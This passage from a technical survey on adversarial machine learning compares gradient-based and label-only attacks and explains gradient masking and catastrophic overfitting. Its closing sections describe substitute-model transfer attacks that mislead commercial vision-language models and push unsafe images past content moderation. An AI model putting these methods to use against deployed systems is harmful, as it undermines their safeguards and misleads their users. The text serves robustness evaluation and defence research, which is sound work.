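where n is the number of input values. With 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this gives 0.84. The formula picks the L2 budget whose set of allowed perturbations has about the same volume as the L-infinity set. Equal volume doesn't make the contest equal, though, since FGSM's own step is still 1.74 long, more than twice what the L2 attack may use. Running both attacks in the same distance avoids the problem.

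### FGSM against the Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues compared FGSM with the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump's slower predecessor, on five undefended networks. They also included DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016), two gradient-based attacks that search for small L2 perturbations in many steps.

The table gives the median, in millionths, of each image's squared L2 distance divided by its number of input values. The last row uses square roots to compare plain distances.

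| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| FGSM's plain distance ÷ Boundary Attack's | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

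Squaring exaggerates the differences. On Inception v3, FGSM's figure is 15 times the Boundary Attack's, but its perturbations are only 3.9 times as long.

Even the plain distances are biased against FGSM. Brendel and colleagues searched for the smallest successful epsilon, so FGSM's budget was no larger than necessary, but they measured L2 distance, which FGSM is not designed to keep small. (Their formula for FGSM omits the sign of the gradient, but the Foolbox version they used includes it.) DeepFool also uses gradients but is designed to keep L2 distance small, and its perturbations are between 0.8 and 1.1 times as large as the Boundary Attack's. FGSM's poor result is therefore weak evidence about the value of gradients.

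The same table allows a rough comparison with HopSkipJump. Because FGSM changes every value by the same amount, the square root of its figure in the table is close to its median epsilon. This gives 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ResNet-50, which correspond to L2 lengths of about 0.28 and 0.39, the latter for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to bring its median L2 distance below FGSM's 0.28, and about 20,000 to match FGSM's L-infinity distance of 0.005. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's medians after 20,000 queries are 0.84 in L2 and 0.007 in L-infinity, both still larger than FGSM's.

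These comparisons use results from two papers that tested different CIFAR-10 networks and different images. Brendel and colleagues say only that their test images were randomly drawn. If the sample included images that the network already misclassified, those images needed no perturbation and lowered the medians. Chen and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images. This difference in image selection alone probably doesn't explain the sevenfold ImageNet gap in L-infinity distance.

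### HopSkipJump against stronger white-box attacks

Chen and colleagues compare targeted HopSkipJump with two white-box attacks that take many steps. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner reached an average L2 distance of 0.33, and BIM, the iterated form of FGSM, reached an average L-infinity distance of 0.014. HopSkipJump reached similar distances with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

On ImageNet, the white-box distances are 0.96 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.01 for BIM. Targeted HopSkipJump's median distances after 20,000 queries were 10.95 and 0.091, about eleven and nine times as large, and they were still far from the white-box distances at 25,000 queries. Untargeted HopSkipJump reached the white-box distances in 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but its task was easier because it could cause any misclassification.

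The white-box figures are averages, while HopSkipJump's are medians. This probably favours HopSkipJump, because a few difficult images can raise an average but barely affect a median. The effect may be small for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues ran the same targeted attack on that dataset, and their median converts to an L2 distance of 0.30, about a tenth below the average of 0.33. For ImageNet, the mismatch strengthens the result, because HopSkipJump did worse despite this likely advantage.

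The Boundary Attack shows a similar pattern when it has enough queries. In targeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues found perturbations 5% longer than Carlini-Wagner's on CIFAR-10, 16% longer on MNIST and 32% longer on VGG-19. In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack did better than Carlini-Wagner on every network except the MNIST one. Lack of gradients therefore seems to matter more when the attacker needs a particular label and the images are large.

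### Both attacks on the same models

Few studies run FGSM and HopSkipJump on the same undefended models. *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, a bachelor's thesis by Shumilin (2025), does so with ART. Shumilin trained two small networks, SwiftFormer-S and RepViT-M1.1, to recognise violent photographs, then attacked 100 violent images with an L-infinity budget of 0.015, or nearly four brightness levels.

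| Attack | Success on SwiftFormer | Success on RepViT | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 100% | 0.03 s |
| DeepFool | 90% | 88% | 0.3 s |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 100% | 4 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 130 s |
| HopSkipJump | 34% | 77% | 330 s |

FGSM succeeded more often than HopSkipJump on both networks and was about 11,000 times faster. But the success rates probably understate HopSkipJump's effectiveness, because Shumilin let it search for a small perturbation and then clipped the result to the budget, which can restore the correct label.

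How much this matters depends on the version of the attack. The L-infinity version already searches for the smallest maximum change that keeps the label wrong, so clipping its result further would usually restore the right label, and a success that needed no clipping would normally fall below the budget. But the successful examples on SwiftFormer have an average L-infinity size equal to the budget, so nearly all of them must have reached it, probably through clipping. This suggests that Shumilin used the L2 version, which is ART's default and doesn't try to limit the largest change. An L-infinity run could have done considerably better.

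The FGSM result on SwiftFormer may also be too low. A full FGSM step has the largest L2 length that an L-infinity budget allows. But FGSM's average L2 length was 1.9 and Auto-PGD's was 3.9, so FGSM can have moved only about a quarter of the values by the full budget. Zero gradient entries would cause this.

The thesis gives running times but no query counts. The attacked images also include those that the networks already misclassified, but this can add only a few percentage points to the success rates, because the networks recognised 98% and 95% of violent images before any attack.

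In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used both attacks on classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions, but never on the same model. They ran FGSM on a neural network and HopSkipJump on two kinds of tree-based model, which have no useful gradients. They argue that when a neural network's gradients are available, limiting the attacker to the network's answers would be an artificial restriction.

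Using a different attack on each model makes sense for someone who only wants the strongest attack on each. But it doesn't measure the effect of access to a model's internals, because any difference between the results could come from the models. Rajhans and Khawarev also tested FGSM on the full test set but HopSkipJump on 120 examples, with only 20 probes in each of eight rounds. Using so few probes is less of a problem here than it would be for images, because the inputs have between 10 and 83 features.

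### Counting the computation

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image to compute the gradient, and trying 32 values of epsilon adds 32 forward passes. A test of 1,000 images therefore takes about 34,000 passes. HopSkipJump uses one forward pass per query, so the same test with 25,000 queries per image takes 25 million forward passes.

A label-only attack can make fewer passes through a model than a white-box one. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool, but 16,000 of each for Carlini-Wagner. HopSkipJump with 25,000 queries makes 25,000 forward passes and no backward ones, fewer than Carlini-Wagner's total of 32,000. In Shumilin's experiment, HopSkipJump nevertheless took two and a half times as long as Carlini-Wagner, so testers should report both time and passes. Passes are easier to compare across computers,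 while time also reflects how well the software batches images.

HopSkipJump needs many queries per image, which limits how many images a test can include and how precisely it can measure the success rate. With 100 images, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The gap between 87% and 34% in Shumilin's results is much too large to be chance, but a gap of five points could easily be.

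### Access or number of steps?

FGSM and HopSkipJump differ both in the attacker's access to the model and in the number of steps, so a direct comparison mixes the two effects. To separate them, the tester can add an attack that uses gradients and takes many steps, such as PGD for L-infinity distance or Carlini-Wagner for L2. The difference between FGSM and PGD then comes from the extra steps, and the difference between PGD and the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump comes mainly from access.

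PGD, the attack in the middle, needs sensible settings. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarev found that average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 was lower under FGSM (61.0%) than under PGD (72.5%). But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. They attributed the result to the step size.

The table below sorts the comparisons by what differs between the attacks. Results and costs appear in the same order as the attacks.

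| Main difference | Attacks | Goal and target | Distance | Cost per image | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | FGSM, BIM | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 3/255 | 1 gradient, 10 gradients | 82.8%, 99.5% success | *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* |
| Steps | FGSM, Auto-PGD | Untargeted, SwiftFormer | L-infinity, 0.015 | 0.03 s, 4 s | 87%, 100% success | Shumilin |
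| Access | DeepFool, Boundary Attack | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | L2 | 44 passes, 1.2 million passes | Boundary Attack's perturbation 15% longer | Brendel and colleagues |
| Access | Carlini-Wagner, HopSkipJump | Targeted, CIFAR-10 | L2 | Not given, 5,000–10,000 queries | Similar distances, about 0.33 | Chen and colleagues |
| Access | BIM, HopSkipJump | Targeted, ImageNet | L-infinity | Not given, 20,000 queries | 0.01, 0.091 | Chen and colleagues |
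| Access and steps | FGSM, HopSkipJump | Untargeted, SwiftFormer | L-infinity, 0.015 | 0.03 s, 330 s | 87%, 34% success | Shumilin |

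## What it means when the black-box attack does better

An attacker who has a model's weights can run every attack that an outsider can. So if HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples where a white-box attack found none within the same budget, the white-box attack was badly chosen or badly run. If that attack was FGSM, the tester should try PGD before looking for another cause. If HopSkipJump still does clearly better, the likely cause is gradient masking, meaning following the model's gradients doesn't lead to its adversarial examples.

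*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes such a case. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031. But adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which suggested that the white-box attack was failing. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker.

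### How a model loses its useful gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of a defence, and they distinguish three causes.

FGSM can fail because the model includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the four-input classifier from the first section rounds each input to one decimal place before computing its score. A tiny change then has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM returns the input unchanged. But an attacker can keep the rounding when running the model and ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient again has the signs (−, +, −, +), and a step of 0.2 gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7), which scores −0.40 and gets the wrong label. This method, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), requires a smooth function that roughly matches the step being replaced.

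Randomness is another cause. If a model resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when they are backpropagated through a very long computation. Defences that clean an image in many rounds before classifying it have this problem. Gradients can vanish in an ordinary network too, as they did in the overconfident CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested.

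Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table shows four of the seven.

| Defence | Images | Cause of the masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
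|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | No useful derivative, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

A fifth defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested against an attack that took only one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each, and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

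These problems persist. *Auto-ART* reports that testers had been using incorrect gradients on defences that clean images with a diffusion model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that when models store their numbers at lower precision to run on small devices, the rounding can make their gradients vanish. This can make the models seem more secure than they are, even though nobody intended the rounding as a defence.

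### HopSkipJump on MNIST defences

HopSkipJump estimates its direction using only the labels the model predicts, so it can work even when the model's gradients are uninformative. Chen and colleagues tested it on several protected classifiers of handwritten digits.

Defensive distillation trains a second network to predict the output probabilities of a first one with the same structure. During training, the network divides its raw scores by a large constant. The owner later removes this division, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanishes.

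Region-based classification picks random points in a small box around the input, classifies each with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input usually don't change that label, and the random points differ from query to query.

The random forest described earlier, with its cut-off between black and white, has no gradient at all.

| Model | Distance limit | Queries | HopSkipJump's success rate |
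|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | L-infinity, 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| | L-infinity, 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| | L2, 3 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | L-infinity, 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| | L2, 3 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Random forest, cut-off 0.1 | L2, 3 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Random forest, cut-off 0.5 | L2, 3 | 25,000 | 99% |
| Adversarially trained network | L-infinity, 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

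These distance limits are generous. On an undefended MNIST network, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance had already fallen to 0.235 after 1,000 queries. The high success rates therefore show that the defences gave little protection within these limits, but not that the attack found tiny perturbations.

With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as the white-box attacks designed for each defence, but didn't beat them. These were the Carlini-Wagner attack on the distilled network and BPDA on the region-based classifier. Chen and colleagues also ran FGSM, but they show its results only as curves, without exact success rates.

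Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted far better. Even after 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of the images, leaving the network's accuracy at 87.58%, while BIM succeeded on 7.4%.

The black-box attack did better here too, but the gap is small and has a simpler explanation than masking. BIM starts only from the original image. PGD, run from 20 random starting points, had lowered the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks to 89.3%, close to HopSkipJump's result. Athalye and colleagues also found no sign of obfuscated gradients in this kind of training, and their attacks did not disprove the claims made for it.

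MNIST is an unusually easy case, though. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that rounding each pixel to black or white makes a digit classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. No such simple defense works for photographs, so good results on digits may not carry over to them.

### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training can cause masking if the attack used in training is too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to train on FGSM examples, giving them and the unaltered images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, this lowered the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the original network gave the newly trained one a slightly higher error rate, 19.6%. This is an early case of a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one.

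Tramèr and colleagues explain how a black-box attack can do better than FGSM. Adversarial training with FGSM lowers the loss on the examples that FGSM produces. It can do this by making the network robust to all small perturbations, or by making the loss curve so sharply around each training image that its slope there poorly predicts the loss further away. In the second case, FGSM produces harmless perturbations, and the training loss is low even though harmful ones still exist.

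They found the second outcome in a network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained on ImageNet for *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), using a variant of FGSM that targets the least likely class. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images with a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
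| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the ordinary network, the attacker does much better with the network's own gradient than with another network's, but on the trained network, the other network's gradient works better. A random step of half the budget moves the attacker away from the sharply curved region, and a single gradient step from there more than doubles the error rate. This combination also causes more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

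The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's but pointed in directions that did not help the attack, so counting zero gradients would not have revealed the problem.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that their networks sometimes classified adversarial examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to identify the label from the regular pattern in the perturbation. If accuracy rises under attack, the tester should check whether the attack is at fault before concluding that the defence works.

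### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that training on FGSM examples can produce robust models if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. For several years, researchers had thought that it could not. Wong et al. trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
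|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The two failed networks show no sign of the failure on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues called it catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images. Stopping training just before the drop preserved some robustness, with 38.86% accuracy under PGD in the first case.

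Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start no longer prevents the collapse at larger budgets. At 16/255, a network trained using FGSM with a random start had 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for one trained on PGD examples. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM works better over short distances.

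Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Both explanations could be right, since a network could lose shared features and learn a trigger-like response in their place.

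In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 training batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero, so the two directions became unrelated. Moving the weights from their running average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness, so the training loss gave the network almost no push back towards its robust state.

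Even PGD can miss the collapse if it takes too few steps. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. A tester who used only the three-step version would have thought training was going well.

Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after every pass through the training data, and to reset the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Together with a modified training loss, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for a network trained on multi-step PGD examples with averaged weights. Pan's method took about an hour, and ordinary PGD training took about two hours.

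None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one other run, robustness on the test images disappeared without a visible warning, while accuracy under PGD on the validation images stayed high. So single-step training can now come close to multi-step training, but the finished model still needs a strong test.

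### Checks to run when the results disagree

The tester should first make sure that both attacks used the same images, distance, budget and goal, and then check the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives six automatic checks with suggested remedies. The table combines the most useful of these signs and checks.

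| Check | Warning sign | What it indicates | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient on a few inputs | It is zero, or the program reports an error | Rounding or another step without a useful derivative, or saturated probabilities | BPDA, or a loss based on raw scores |
| Measure the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | It differs by 10% or more on average | Randomness or a very noisy loss | Average over many random draws |
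| Compare FGSM with PGD | FGSM finds more errors | PGD gets stuck or has bad settings | Random starts and different step sizes |
| Look at PGD's last ten steps | They bring 1% or more of the total improvement | PGD stopped too early | More steps or larger ones |
| Save every point PGD visits | An earlier point fooled the model but the final one doesn't | The program returns the wrong point | Keep the best point |
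| Remove the budget | Some inputs still keep the right label | The attack is failing | A different loss |
| Try 100,000 random points within the budget | They include errors on images where PGD found none | The gradients are misleading | An attack adapted to the model |

The first two checks are quick, so Pintor and colleagues recommend running them on a small sample before the full attack. The check for a wrong final point matters even with well-known software, because in 2021 they found this mistake in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

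Another check compares the slope given by the gradient with the change in loss after a tiny step. *DRIFT* (2025) does this in ten random directions per image and reports typical differences between 0.001 and 0.01, with gradients of ordinary size. This is good evidence that the software computes the gradient correctly. But the check can miss the kind of masking that Tramèr and colleagues found, where the slope may be accurate at the image itself but misleading a short distance away. The tester should repeat the comparison with steps as large as the budget.

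HopSkipJump's successful examples can also help locate the problem. The tester can take an image on which only HopSkipJump succeeded, move in small steps along a straight line from the original to the adversarial version, and record the loss at each step. If the loss stays flat and then rises, PGD probably had no slope to follow. If it first falls and then rises, the gradient at the original image pointed away from this adversarial example. Starting PGD partway along the line shows whether the gradients become useful there.

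If HopSkipJump finds no more errors than PGD, the gradients may be informative, but the result doesn't prove it. If both attacks fail, the model may be robust, or the attacks may have failed for separate reasons. According to *Auto-ART*, no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system, so testers still need to use judgment. Pintor and colleagues also warn that passing all their checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

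### When HopSkipJump fails too

Some papers treat a weak black-box attack as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradients. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 18.7% of inputs, with an average of 1,923 queries. It concludes that the defence is genuinely robust because white-box and black-box attacks had similar results. But the defence reduces the precision of its inputs, and rounding can erase the tiny changes that HopSkipJump uses to find its direction. The low success rate could therefore come from the same rounding that makes gradients useless.

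*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a similar argument with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points. SPSA did worse than PGD on most of the models tested, and the paper takes this to rule out masking. But it used only 16 or 32 points per estimate, so SPSA may have been too weak. The same test did reveal masking in one model, and that positive result is much more informative than the negative ones.

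A failed attack on a randomised defence can be misleading. Randomly wrong labels make HopSkipJump's perturbations much larger, but they don't move the classifier's underlying decision boundary. PopSkipJump, a modified attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, allows for inconsistent answers, and its perturbations were as small with 10% wrong labels as with none. It also did as well against several published randomised defences as HopSkipJump did against the same models without them. The defences had disrupted HopSkipJump's search for the boundary but added almost no robustness.

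## Attacking a hidden model through a substitute

FGSM needs a gradient, but the gradient can come from a model other than the target. An attacker who can't see the target's parameters can compute the step on a substitute model, to which they have full access, and then send the altered image to the target. The target receives no input before that image. This is called a transfer attack, and it is white-box with respect to the substitute but black-box with respect to the target.

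### Why a borrowed gradient works

FGSM run on the target would pick the perturbation within the budget that has the largest dot product with the target's gradient. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an attack can work with any perturbation whose dot product with that gradient is positive, as long as epsilon is large enough.

The four-input classifier from the first section shows how a poorly matched substitute weakens the attack. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and the attacker has to lower its score by 0.40. Suppose the attacker runs FGSM on a linear substitute that has one weight with the wrong sign.

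| Wrong sign in the substitute | FGSM step | Change in the target's score | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−, +, −, +) | −4 × epsilon | 0.10 |
| Third weight | (−, +, +, +) | −3 × epsilon | 0.133 |
| First weight | (+, +, −, +) | 0 | No budget works |

A picture has thousands of values, so a single wrong sign rarely matters this much. If all the target's gradient entries have the same size and a share p of the signs match, the borrowed step has 2p − 1 times the effect of the target's own FGSM step. With 60% of the signs right, it has a fifth of the effect, which on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 11 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

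Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary digit classifier and one of the same kind that they had trained on FGSM examples.

| Examples made on | Error rate of the ordinary network | Error rate of the FGSM-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The FGSM-trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Using another network's gradient more than halved the attack's effect on the ordinary network. Transfer works better between networks that differ only in their random seeds. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve such networks using the gradient of one member, the ensemble's error rate was 87.9%, compared with 91.1% when the attack used all twelve.

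Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that fooled a maxout network and tested two simpler classifiers on them. When the linear softmax classifier was also wrong, it predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would match about 11% of the time.

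Goodfellow and colleagues explain these shared mistakes by arguing that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. Training finds roughly the same weights for that classifier even on different samples of the data, so a perturbation that exploits those weights works on many networks. The RBF network's lower agreement fits this explanation, but they accept that it doesn't cover every shared mistake.

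Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for the similarity inside the networks by comparing how different networks arrange the same 1,000 pictures in their last five layers. Two public image encoders and two larger target models had similar arrangements, and the best match was not always in the final layer. They then built an attack that works on several late layers at once, and it transferred much better than attacks on the final layer alone. This supports their explanation, although the new attack also differed from the older ones in other ways.

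### Buying labels to train a substitute

Adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on separate data. An attacker can often download a suitable public model to use as the substitute, or train one on data collected for the same task. If neither is possible, the attacker can train a substitute using the target's outputs as labels.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a procedure that needs only a few starting images:

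1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for a label for each one.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Alter every input by a small step along the sign of the substitute's gradient, and add the results to the set.
5. Go back to step 2 with the larger set.

In step 4, the attacker looks for inputs where the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels there are most informative about the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as queries, but the substitute learned nothing useful. The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

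The researchers first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers. The target misclassified 84.24% of the images they altered by running FGSM on the substitute with a budget of 0.3. They trained a second substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using it. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its boundaries run in similar directions to the target's.

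They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the substitute. The table gives the targets' error rates on 10,000 altered test images. For the run with 2,000 queries, the researchers altered only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds and occasionally reversed the direction of the step.

| Queries in total | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
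|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These results made transfer a practical concern, but the targets were easy. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three hosted models themselves by uploading MNIST digits, and Amazon's was a logistic regression, which has almost no resistance to FGSM at this budget. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests is trained on the customer's data, whereas Google's ready-made Cloud Vision service was trained on large amounts of Google's own data.

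More complex pictures also take more queries. To attack a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 images, and the doubling raised the number of queries to 32,000 or 64,000. Between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples transferred.

In their results, the substitute's architecture seems to matter somewhat, although they concluded that it matters little. In one comparison on digits, adversarial examples made with a substitute that had the target's architecture fooled the target 76% of the time, while those made with eight other substitutes fooled it between 43% and 66% of the time. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, which are standard for images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to substitutes and targets based on different learning methods.

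A substitute can also get around gradient masking, because its gradients are useful even when the target's are not. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples made with the classifier's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those made with a substitute's gradients fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the substitute attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

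### Commercial vision-language models

Since 2025, most of the striking results have involved vision-language models, which take pictures as input and produce text. These models first pass the picture through a vision encoder, which turns it into lists of numbers called embeddings. Many use an encoder from CLIP, a family of public networks trained to match pictures with captions, or a similar one. An attacker can therefore download a reasonable substitute for a commercial model's vision encoder.

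*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) introduced M-Attack, which tries to make a commercial model describe a source photograph as if it were a target photograph. In each of 300 steps, it crops a random part of the altered source, enlarges it, and computes its embedding with three CLIP models. It then uses the sign of the gradient to adjust the pixel values so that the embedding becomes more similar to the target's. This is BIM with a different loss. M-Attack sends no queries to the commercial model while preparing the image.

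Li and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The most prominent results in this line of work use a perturbation budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the common ImageNet budget of 4/255, at which the attack mostly fails.

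Models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable as those that don't. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1 and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7, compared with 37% on the ordinary version. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the vision encoder has misread the picture. Nie and colleagues later found that more reasoning effort did not reliably protect models and could strengthen the attack's effect.

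Some newer commercial models resisted M-Attack better, but attacks improved too. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack and their own PRAF-Attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a budget of 16/255 and a stricter measure of success than Li and colleagues used. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time and PRAF-Attack 92.5%. On the newer GPT-5.4, the rates were 23.0% and 60.8%. However, PRAF-Attack succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

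Nie and colleagues used the same three CLIP substitutes for M-Attack and their own O-Attack. Across ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. They also used O-Attack to get unsafe images past content moderation. In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack, IAU-FOA, consistently did better than earlier transfer attacks on both public and commercial models.

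Other services that rely on image embeddings are vulnerable too. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (May 2025) used a single CLIP substitute to steer image searches on Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD towards a chosen concept.

### Several substitutes and many small steps

Any model's gradient reflects both the task, which other models share, and accidents of its own training. Only the shared part helps in attacking the target. Averaging the gradients of several substitutes keeps this part, while the accidental parts partly cancel out.

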